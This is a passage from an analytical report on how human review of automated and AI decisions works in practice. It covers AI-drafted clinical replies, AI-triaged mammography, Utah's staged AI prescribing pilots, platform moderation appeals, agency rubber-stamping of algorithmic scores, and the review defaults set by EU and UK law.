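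Neither result shows that people became more attentive. Suppose pharmacists override 930 of 1,000 warnings, and the hospital then removes 500 that they always overrode. They will now override 430 of 500, so the override rate falls from 93% to 86% even if they treat every remaining warning as before. Fewer interruptions are still worth having, but to show that a shorter queue improves scrutiny, a hospital would have to check whether clinicians miss fewer serious warnings afterwards.

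Another option is to make alerts less intrusive. Roshanov and colleagues describe a New Zealand system that reminded family doctors about diabetes tests with a slowly flashing icon, which they could click when they wanted to read the message. The icon appears by default, but doctors still have to seek out the advice, and advice that had to be sought out had the worst record in the trials reviewed by Kawamoto and colleagues. An office that replaces approval prompts with a "3 items to review" badge faces the same trade-off, because the badge interrupts staff less but relies on them to open the items.

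Alerts might disrupt people less if they were better timed. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. The New York reminders usually appeared at that moment. One interviewee wanted more alerts of a different kind, such as a single message when all of a patient's blood tests were back.

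If alerts remain a nuisance, staff may turn them off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reports that staff sometimes deliberately disabled or avoided alarms after earlier fatigue. Like the coding agent users who bypassed permission checks, they went from paying too little attention to some alerts to not reviewing them at all, which lowered the review rate.

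### Draft replies to patients

Some hospitals use generative AI to draft replies to messages that patients send through an online portal. Like the refund clerk, the clinician decides whether to send what the software wrote. The clinician can also edit the draft or write a new reply.

Clinicians discard most of these drafts. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* reports a live pilot at Stanford in which 162 clinicians sent 12,844 replies. A draft was available for 75% of them. The average clinician used 20% of the available drafts. Heavy users of the inbox used fewer, so clinicians as a group used only about 14%, or roughly one draft for every nine replies sent. Use varied widely by job:

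| | Available drafts used by the average clinician |
|---|---|
| Primary care pharmacists | 44% |
| Digestive and liver clinic nurses | 29% |
| Digestive and liver clinic doctors and advanced practitioners | 24% |
| Primary care doctors and advanced practitioners | 15% |
| Primary care nurses | 11% |

There were only eight pharmacists and four primary care nurses, so their figures are rough.

These clinicians were clearly not approving whatever the AI wrote. One reason may be that rejecting a draft added little work, since they had to answer the patient either way and writing a short reply could take no longer than reading and correcting the AI's. AI drafts are generally longer than clinicians' own replies, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. Faults of style were also easy to see. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records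 and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, which covers a live rollout at the University of California San Diego, some physicians disliked the "overly nice" tone or thought the drafts recommended appointments too often.

Clinicians probably use drafted replies more often when the reply window opens with the draft already in it, because keeping the draft is then the default and starting afresh means deleting it. If the window opens empty, using the draft takes a deliberate step. The 20% use rate in the Stanford pilot suggests that starting afresh was easy there. A hospital that preselected the draft could not take higher use as evidence that the drafts had improved.

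Frequent rejection of drafts also doesn't show that clinicians catch the errors in the ones they keep. Live pilots record edits, but a count of changed words doesn't distinguish a corrected dose from a friendlier greeting.

The drafts did not save measurable time at Stanford, although clinicians reported less workload and exhaustion, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. The lack of time savings is reassuring in one respect, because a sharp fall in time per reply could have meant that clinicians had stopped checking.

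### One radiologist or two

The best trial of using AI to decide how much human checking a case gets was in breast screening. In many screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to either this standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. Scans with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists could see the AI's assessment while they read.

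The *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* position paper summarises the results, including the latest ones on cancers that screening missed:

| | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Radiologists' reading workload | standard | 44% lower |
| Interval cancers | standard | 12% lower, but could be chance |
| Sensitivity | standard | 6.7 percentage points higher |
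| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, are the equivalent of errors that surface later. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, which corresponds to the share of faults caught overall. Specificity is the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared. The trial therefore found that radiologists could do much less reading without missing more cancers, and that they probably missed fewer.

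The fall in workload also shows roughly how many scans got a second reader. If every scan gets one reading and a share *h* gets a second, the average falls from 2 readings per scan to 1 + *h*. A 44% reduction leaves 1.12 readings per scan, so about 12% of scans went to two radiologists.

Those scans contained most of the cancers that people could see. In Norwegian screening data, the version of the software used in MASAI gave 87% of the cancers that radiologists had detected a score of 10. Combined with the Swedish figures, this suggests that roughly one in 20 of the highest-scoring scans would contain a detectable cancer, compared with one in 1,000 of the others. Since people miss rare targets more often, radiologists may have found it easier to stay alert when reading the highest-scoring scans. But only 45% of the Norwegian interval cancers, which radiologists had not detected at screening,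 scored 10, so a second reader would not have seen most of them.

The trial gave radiologists a risk score and other AI support while also reducing the number of second readings. The extra cancers detected may be due more to that support than to the way the AI assigned readers. No group had both AI support and two readers for every scan, so the trial cannot separate the two effects.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement found more cancers than conventional double reading. It protects the radiologists' judgement from the AI's influence, as independent verification does in survey coding, but it adds to the work.

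In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan. The trial is therefore good evidence for using AI to decide who gets a second check, but much weaker evidence for using it to remove the only check. In a comparable arrangement at the refund shop, a clerk would check every claim and a second clerk would check the riskiest eighth. Under opt-in review, most claims would not be checked by a clerk.

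### Loosening review in stages

Utah is testing a design that eventually lets an AI's decisions take effect without individual review. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI prescribes acne creams and similar treatments to adults. The AI can choose only from approved options, and the pilot excludes severe acne and drugs taken by mouth.

The state's AI office and the press describe the stages differently. The office's version, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, covers this type of pilot in general, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes Nolla's:

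| Stage | Nolla's pilot, as reported | State's general description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a physician approves every prescription, for 100 patients | two physicians approve every prescription |
| 2 | the AI prescribes and a physician reviews the decisions daily, up to the 500th patient | physicians review afterwards, weekly |
| 3 | a physician reviews a sample weekly | physicians review at least 10% monthly, plus every reported harm or disagreement |

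Moving from the first stage to the second changes the verdict default. A physician still looks at each prescription, but if the physician does nothing, the patient gets the treatment instead of waiting. Moving to the third stage changes the review default, because a physician will then see most prescriptions only if something goes wrong or the patient asks for a physician. Patients can request a free consultation with a physician at any time.

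A pilot can advance only if physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed none of the conditions that should make it stop. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. But the agreement rate only measures how often physicians approve, so physicians who approved everything without checking would score 100%, and their pilot would qualify for lighter review sooner than one with careful physicians. The state also has outside auditors test the system's safeguards, which could expose faults that the physicians miss.

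The early stages also include few patients. If physicians spot every serious error and find none among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If they find none among 500, it could be as high as 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne cream, where a wrong choice usually does limited harm, but not for a blood thinner.

The conditions for advancing can tighten, as they did in an earlier Utah pilot. Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, originally had to complete a total of 250 prescriptions before it could apply to move to its second phase. The lists of approved drugs in Utah's refill pilots run to about 200, so that total could leave many drugs almost untested. In April 2026, members of the state's medical licensing board wrote to the state about the pilot (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the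 Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The agreement now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medications before that group can advance.

Once a pilot reaches the sampling stage, review mostly serves to measure the AI instead of correcting it. If physicians review a random 10% of prescriptions, they will see only one in ten isolated mistakes, usually after the patient has the drug. They are much more likely to see a recurring fault. If the same fault affects 20 patients, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that the sample includes at least one of them, though the physician would still have to recognise the fault. After a serious failure, the state requires the pilot to return to full human review, so recognising one error can restore the check for all later patients.

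## Content moderation records: automatic removal, human checks and appeals

Content moderation means finding and acting on posts that break the law or a platform's own rules. As in the refund shop, software makes most of the decisions, and only some of the people affected ask for a second look. But the largest social media platforms together make millions of these decisions a day, and they publish some of the results.

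### From upload to appeal

The details differ between platforms, but a post typically goes through these steps:

1. Software scores how likely the post is to break a rule.
2. If the score is very high, the software may remove the post at once. If the score is lower but still suspicious, a moderator looks at the post and decides. Otherwise the post stays up.
3. If the post comes down, the platform notifies the user who posted it.
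4. The user can appeal, and the platform then looks at the post again.

YouTube says that in most cases its software only flags content, and a trained person evaluates it before YouTube takes any action. This is opt-out review, because flagged content goes to a person by default. An appeal is opt-in review, because the user whose post was removed has to ask for it.

Appeals can correct wrongful removals but not missed violations, because users whose posts wrongly stay up have no reason to appeal. Other users can report those posts, which is a second kind of opt-in review, but a post that circulates only among people who like it may never be reported.

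Companies can move posts between these routes without changing how moderators work. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company raised the score at which its software removes posts and sometimes required several layers of review first. Meta also uses language models to take posts out of the human queue when it is highly confident that they break no rules. If the model is wrong about one of those posts, no moderator sees the post unless somebody reports it.

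### YouTube's switch to automatic removal in 2020

When the pandemic sent moderators home in 2020, YouTube lost much of its capacity for human review. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), it could either remove only as many videos as the remaining moderators had time to check or let software remove videos that nobody had checked. It chose to let software remove unchecked videos, and the second quarter of 2020 was the first full quarter under this arrangement.

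The table combines YouTube's figures with the counts in Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*:

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
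| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Appeals became twice as likely to succeed, which suggests that more of the removals were wrong. Yet users appealed almost the same share of removals as before. One reason may be that YouTube stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties against a channel, for most videos that software removed without a human check. Users who got no strike had less to gain from an appeal.

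Appeals seem to have replaced only a small part of the missing human review. YouTube says that in a normal quarter, its moderators clear millions of videos that the software has flagged. If the software had removed just one million of those harmless videos in the second quarter, the 161,000 reinstatements on appeal would have restored at most 16% of them. The true number of harmless videos removed is unknown, because the software may flag videos for human review that it would not remove on its own. Still, the gap between millions of cleared videos and 161,000 reinstatements is some of the best real-world evidence that opt-in review can miss many errors that opt-out review would catch.

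YouTube also lowered its threshold for removal during the switch, so the results don't isolate the effect of the review default. It accepted more mistakes in sensitive areas such as violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. People may also have uploaded different videos during lockdowns. YouTube assigned extra resources to appeals, which could have affected how many succeeded. Search Engine Journal reported that human moderators later resumed vetting potentially harmful videos.

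Instagram didn't have the staff to handle appeals during the same months. According to the digital rights group EFF, it removed more than 380,000 posts for alleged terrorist content in the second quarter, compared with about 440,000 in the first. Appeals against such removals fell from around 8,100 to zero because the company had severely limited human review of appeals. The absence of successful appeals therefore doesn't show that the removals were correct.

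### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Half of YouTube's appeals succeeded, but the share of all its removals that were wrong may have been lower. Users chose which removals to appeal, and those who had broken no rule were probably much more likely to do so.

Suppose that 10% of the 11.4 million removals were wrong, which would be 1.14 million videos. Suppose also that the staff who handled appeals recognised 90% of the wrongful removals they saw and never reinstated a video that broke the rules. The 161,000 reinstated videos would then have come from about 179,000 appeals against wrongful removals. The review rate would be 179,000 out of 1.14 million, or 15.7%, so

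share of wrongful removals corrected = 15.7% × 90% = 14%.

The same appeals record fits very different error rates:

| Assumed share of removals that were wrong | Wrongful removals | Review rate | Catch rate | Wrongful removals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 228,000 | 78% | 90% | 71% |
| 10% | 1.14 million | 16% | 90% | 14% |
| 25% | 2.85 million | 6% | 90% | 6% |

In the 10% case, users would have appealed against about 16% of wrongful removals and 1.4% of correct ones. With this elevenfold difference, half of appeals could succeed even though only 10% of removals were wrong. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the record alone can only show that between 1.4% and 98.6% of removals were wrong.

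To find its error rate, a platform has to recheck a sample of removals chosen regardless of whether anyone appealed. Meta publishes the percentage of removals that were correct, which it calls enforcement precision. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026, which means about one removal in 12 was still a mistake.

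Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. One removal in ten could still be wrong, because the vast majority of posts are never removed. The share of removals that are wrong is the relevant number for deciding whether a person should check posts before they are removed.

### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires platforms that remove or restrict a user's content to give the user a statement of reasons and send a copy to a public database. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up.

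Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the rules for handling complaints. If a complaint shows that a platform's decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. It must also explain its answer to the complaint and tell the user about other remedies, including independent dispute bodies. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means.

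The Act therefore guarantees human involvement once somebody complains, but it does not require a person to check a post before removal. Requiring people to supervise decisions is also weaker than requiring them to scrutinise those decisions. Other laws give people similar rights to ask for human review of official and credit decisions.

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined 630 million statements of reasons that eight large platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. The share of fully automated decisions is hard to establish. TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although their own transparency reports describe extensive automation. X marked almost all of its statements as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues find implausible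 because X usually acted on the same day the content appeared.

The totals don't always match either. YouTube's transparency report lists about 30 million actions that YouTube took against user content on its own initiative, but the database contains only 170,000. Researchers could reach very different conclusions about how much YouTube removes, depending on which source they use.

Maynard compiled the complaints that platforms reported for the same half-year in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. Platforms at least partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome. Over the Act's first two years, users challenged 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026).

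Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing in the data to a self-graded error rate. Combining his figures with the numbers of actions that Trujillo and colleagues took from the platforms' reports shows how misleading that could be:

| | Actions on the platform's own initiative | Complaints | Share reversed | Reversals per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 15.4 million | 46.2% | 28 |
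| YouTube, including ads | 78.2 million | 7.0 million | 9.6% | 9 |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.13 million | 11.8% | 0.8 |

YouTube and Snapchat reversed similar shares of complaints, but YouTube reversed about 11 times as many decisions per action taken, because its users complained far more often. YouTube may have made more mistakes, or its users may have had more at stake or found it easier to complain. The figures in the last column are approximate, because some complaints concern other kinds of decisions, such as a refusal to remove a reported post.

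The number of moderation decisions TikTok reversed is also hard to reconcile with its stated accuracy. It reported 97.6% precision for its automated moderation, which implies that about 6.2 million of its 258.7 million actions were wrong. Yet it reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. Either precision was lower than reported, or the precision and reversal figures cover different decisions.

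Accuracy, another of the reported measures, is almost useless for judging oversight. Facebook reported that its automated moderation was 100% accurate after rounding, but that its recall, the share of violations it detects, was only 52%. Nearly all posts are harmless, so a system that missed half the violations would still classify almost every post correctly. The missed violations will reach a moderator only by some other route, such as a user's report.

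### How easy it is to ask, and who answers

Under opt-in review, anything that discourages complaints lowers the review rate. Maynard counts 1.65 million suspensions, nearly all on YouTube, of people whom platforms accused of repeatedly making manifestly unfounded complaints. These suspensions may spare moderators many pointless complaints, but they could also stop a user from challenging a later decision that was wrong.

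The design of an appeal form can also affect the catch rate, because it determines whether users can explain what went wrong. The law firm Slaughter and May describes a preliminary finding by the Commission that Facebook and Instagram do not appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Meta denies breaking the law. If the finding is correct, a moderator handling one of these appeals knows little more than that the user disagrees.

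Users who lose an internal complaint can take it to an independent dispute body, but very few do. For the second half of 2025, Maynard counts about one such dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints with a disclosed outcome. The dispute bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the 7,770 cases they decided.

Some of these defeats are default decisions. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), platforms do not provide the content in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts. The centre then decides for the user without having seen the posts that led to the suspension. These decisions may be a fair response to an uncooperative platform, but they are not evidence that its original decision was wrong.

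### Moderators' workload and accuracy

The volume of decisions is much of the reason opt-in review is attractive. TikTok's 258.7 million actions come to about 1.4 million a day. If a moderator needed one minute for each, checking them all before they took effect would fill about 2,900 eight-hour shifts every day. Reviewing only the 15.4 million complaints at the same pace would fill about 175 shifts a day. Checking first would take even more time than estimated here, because moderators would also have to look at flagged posts that turned out to be harmless.

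Human moderators also make mistakes. Meta's estimates of how much nudity, violence and bullying people saw on Facebook rose in late 2025, which Meta attributed largely to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label its samples. This suggests that reviewers had previously missed some violations in the samples Meta used to measure its own performance. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that AI tools would help with this measurement starting with the next report. If those tools miss the same violations as the tools that remove posts, the estimates will leave those violations out.

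Meta is replacing much of its human review with AI. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that AI already handled half of content review in June and that Meta wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) adds that the target applies to specific content formats. In March, Meta (2026) said that people would keep making the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

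By November, some employees were describing the result as a mess. They told the Guardian that some teams had shrunk to half or two thirds of their former size, that the AI systems struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected (summarised in Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

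Both accounts could be accurate. Results can improve by 13% on average and still get worse in particular languages, and a system that makes fewer mistakes can still leave users worse off if fewer people are available to correct them. Meta's test also compares AI with people as alternatives, so it doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes a moderator would catch before they took effect. Meta would need to know that to choose between automatic removal and a human check.

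### Waiting for users to report posts

In January 2025, Meta began to rely more on user reports before acting on less severe violations, though it kept searching for illegal and high-severity content. As a result, many posts with less severe violations are now reviewed only if a user reports them.

Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, and it wanted to make fewer mistakes. It said it had halved mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. Users also appealed less often, and Meta restored fewer posts.

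Meta could have achieved these results without improving its judgement, simply by removing fewer posts. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly. If it skipped a random half of those removals, it would make about 75 mistakes, but about 15% of its removals would still be wrong. Social Media Today similarly notes that fewer removals naturally produce fewer mistakes. Meta's later precision figures suggest that its error rate also fell somewhat, if it measured them in the same way as its December estimate. Meta also switched off some error-prone automated systems and required more confidence before removing posts, so the reliance on user reports cannot explain all of the improvement.

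The downside of the change should be more harmful posts left up because nobody reported them. Meta estimates how often people encounter content that breaks its rules, a measure it calls prevalence. In the first quarter after the change, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta blamed increased sharing of such posts, but acknowledged that its efforts to reduce mistakes had contributed to the rise in violent content.

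By the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of violent content on Facebook had reached 0.20–0.21%, about three times its level before the change. Not all of this increase can be attributed to the new default, because Meta had changed how reviewers label samples in the meantime and linked the latest rise to real-world events. Meta also changed its content rules in January 2025. The digital rights group SMEX (2025) warns that this affects what counts as a violation such as hate speech, so stable figures could hide an increase in posts that would have broken the old rules.

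### Product launches without a human check by default

Meta has also changed how it reviews its own products. According to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report by the American broadcaster NPR based on internal documents, human assessors used to have to approve new features and updates before launch. They looked for risks to privacy and to children, and for ways a feature could spread harmful content. Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements.

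According to the documents, Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments. Human review would switch from opt-out to opt-in, though people would still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or where the team wants more feedback.

Product teams that can ask for a review have a reason not to, because it could delay their own launch, whereas a customer who was wrongly denied a refund gains from a second look. Allyn and Bond report that Meta judges product teams partly on how fast they launch. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told them that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, are not judged mainly on privacy and have no incentive to prioritise it. He added that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. In terms of the checking model, asking for a review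 can delay the team, while users bear most of the loss if something goes wrong.

Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep using human expertise for new and complex issues. But the documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. The AI's assessment of whether a project is low-risk depends on what the team writes in the questionnaire, so a team that doesn't recognise a risk may neither mention it nor ask for a person to review the project.

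Meta also said it audits automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. Like the sampling stage of Utah's prescribing pilots, an audit after launch would come too late to protect the first users, but it could lead Meta to fix the product or restore human review for similar projects.

Later reports suggest that Meta's wider automation plans may not be running smoothly. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company had explored cutting some teams by up to 60%, then cancelled a second round of layoffs because its AI agents had underdelivered. This concerns staffing across the company, so it does not show whether the automated risk reviews missed anything that human assessors would have caught.

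## Case reports from agencies and insurers, and the law on human review

Government agencies and insurers often have a person sign off on their software's recommendations. Most public information about these reviews comes from journalists, campaigners and auditors, who tend to investigate where they already suspect a problem. Their reports show how a procedure can make it easier to agree with the software than to overrule it, but they don't show how common such procedures are.

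### Procedures that favour agreement

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Advisers could change the category. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that they did so in 0.58% of cases. According to the EDPS briefing, managers who discouraged overrides feared scrutiny from higher authorities, and advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override.

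In Catalonia, prison staff use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, and the estimate can affect parole. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with it in 3.2% of cases. Spanish police officers departed from VioGén's domestic violence scores in about 5% of cases. They could raise a score but not lower it.

These rates limit how many errors people can have corrected. If each system had been wrong in one case in ten, the limits would be:

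| | Recommendations changed | Largest possible share of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | 0.58% | 6% |
| RisCanvi | 3.2% | 32% |
| VioGén | 5% | 50% |

Nobody knows the true error rates, so the table does not show which staff were most careful. The override rates may also understate how much staff influenced the results, because in all three systems they entered some of the information behind the score. Someone who expected a wrong result could have changed an answer instead of overriding the score.

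Later discoveries are also hard to interpret. The New York Times reported in 2024 that, of 98 women who were killed after VioGén assessed them, 55 had been rated at negligible or low risk. That is a serious failure of the combined system, but it does not show how many of the 55 scores a careful officer would have recognised as wrong. Killings are rare and most women get a low score, so some victims would have low scores even if officers scrutinised every case.

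The clearest example of a system that makes disagreeing more work than agreeing is a UK Home Office tool that recommends what to do in immigration cases. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation but not why they accepted one, citing documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International. The caseload included about 41,000 people facing possible removal from the country. The Home Office said that a person remained responsible for each decision. The documents did not include an acceptance rate, so the effect of the rule is unknown. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, requiring extra work to reject an answer made people miss more errors but also reject fewer correct answers.

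ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes software at the American health insurer Cigna that flagged claims where the diagnosis did not match a list of accepted tests and treatments. Company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a patient's file.

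The figure is strong evidence of rubber-stamping, but it does not show how many denials were wrong. If the software matched diagnoses and treatments accurately, careful doctors would have denied many of the same claims. Patients could be left with the bill after a denial, but Cigna said the process did not prevent care, because they had already had the treatment. It also said the process helped it pay doctors faster.

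Performance targets can have the same effect as batch approval. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and had the authority to disagree with them, but the EDPS briefing says that many processed them without proper review because policies and performance targets rewarded volume.

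### Judges who did depart from the default

Research on bail in Kentucky shows that experienced officials do not always accept a recommended default. A 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. For defendants with low or moderate scores, the law recommended release without a cash payment by default, but judges could still decide otherwise.

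*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges were more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with more white residents also followed the new default more often.

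Overriding the recommendation therefore does not prove that a judge scrutinised it well. Some judges may have known something important that the score left out, but this would explain the whole pattern only if it happened more often with Black defendants. The judges had far more freedom to disagree than the Polish advisers did, and in using it, they sometimes treated similar people differently.

These were changes to the verdict default. A judge decided every case before and after the law, so the research cannot show what would happen if a judge saw only the cases that somebody contested.

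### The law as a choice of default

The GDPR, the European Union's general data protection law, sets something close to a default of human review. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Regulators and courts read this as a prohibition, so a bank that wants software to refuse loans must normally involve a person even if no customer asks.

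*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) summarises three exceptions. An organisation can automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law with adequate safeguards authorises it, or if the person consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the customer has a right to human intervention but has to ask for it. A consent box on a loan application can therefore change human review from the default to something the customer must request.

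The prohibition would achieve little if a token signature were enough to avoid it. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed a related problem in a 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even when a person has both formal and real power to change it.

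The ruling makes rubber-stamping riskier for organisations, but it is hard for outsiders to apply. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person actually made a decision.

The United Kingdom has moved further towards opt-in review. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can automate most significant decisions that don't involve especially sensitive data, such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention on request, so a decision will usually stand if nobody asks for intervention.

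| | What happens if nobody asks for a person |
|---|---|
| GDPR, general rule | a person must still be involved in the decision |
| GDPR, contract or consent exception | the automated decision stands |
| UK Act, most decisions without sensitive data | the automated decision stands |

The GDPR may change. The European Commission has proposed amendments that would replace the prohibition in Article 22 with a different structure, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, also objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise among member states that appeared to remove the changes to Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They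 will next negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The default in Article 22 remains in force until those talks end.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

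Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risks, but it does not generally specify which outputs a person must review. One employer might have a recruiter approve every rejection of a job applicant, while another has someone monitor a dashboard. Both would have to show that the oversight was effective, but the Act largely leaves the review default to them and their suppliers.

An important exception is that when a system identifies someone remotely from a face or other physical feature, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a wrong match in those areas can do great harm.

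A second check helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If each misses half of the false matches and their misses are unrelated, only a quarter will get past both, but the second person adds nothing if the same lookalikes fool them both. Separate verification is not necessarily the blind checking that survey researchers call independent verification, because both verifiers may have seen the system's answer.

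The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates also appear in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
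| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | by 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already on the market before the first two dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using an old hiring system without meeting Article 14. The same regulation softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Separate rules still require organisations to give the people who oversee high-risk systems the training and authority they need.

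Even when the duties apply, the one about automation bias will be difficult to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 14 places the duty on the system's supplier, but workload, training and accountability depend on the organisation that uses the system. A supplier might also treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice, and the developer surveys described earlier give little reason to think a notice would help much.

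Proving a breach is also difficult. A single wrong approval could have many causes, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look at how long reviewers took or what information they had. For some decisions, people also disagree about what counts as an error. Suppose a supplier says its hiring system is fair if the selection rate for women is at least 80% of the rate for men. If an employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. An overseer might reasonably attribute this to the small numbers, and the supplier's threshold does not determine whether the result is discriminatory under the law.

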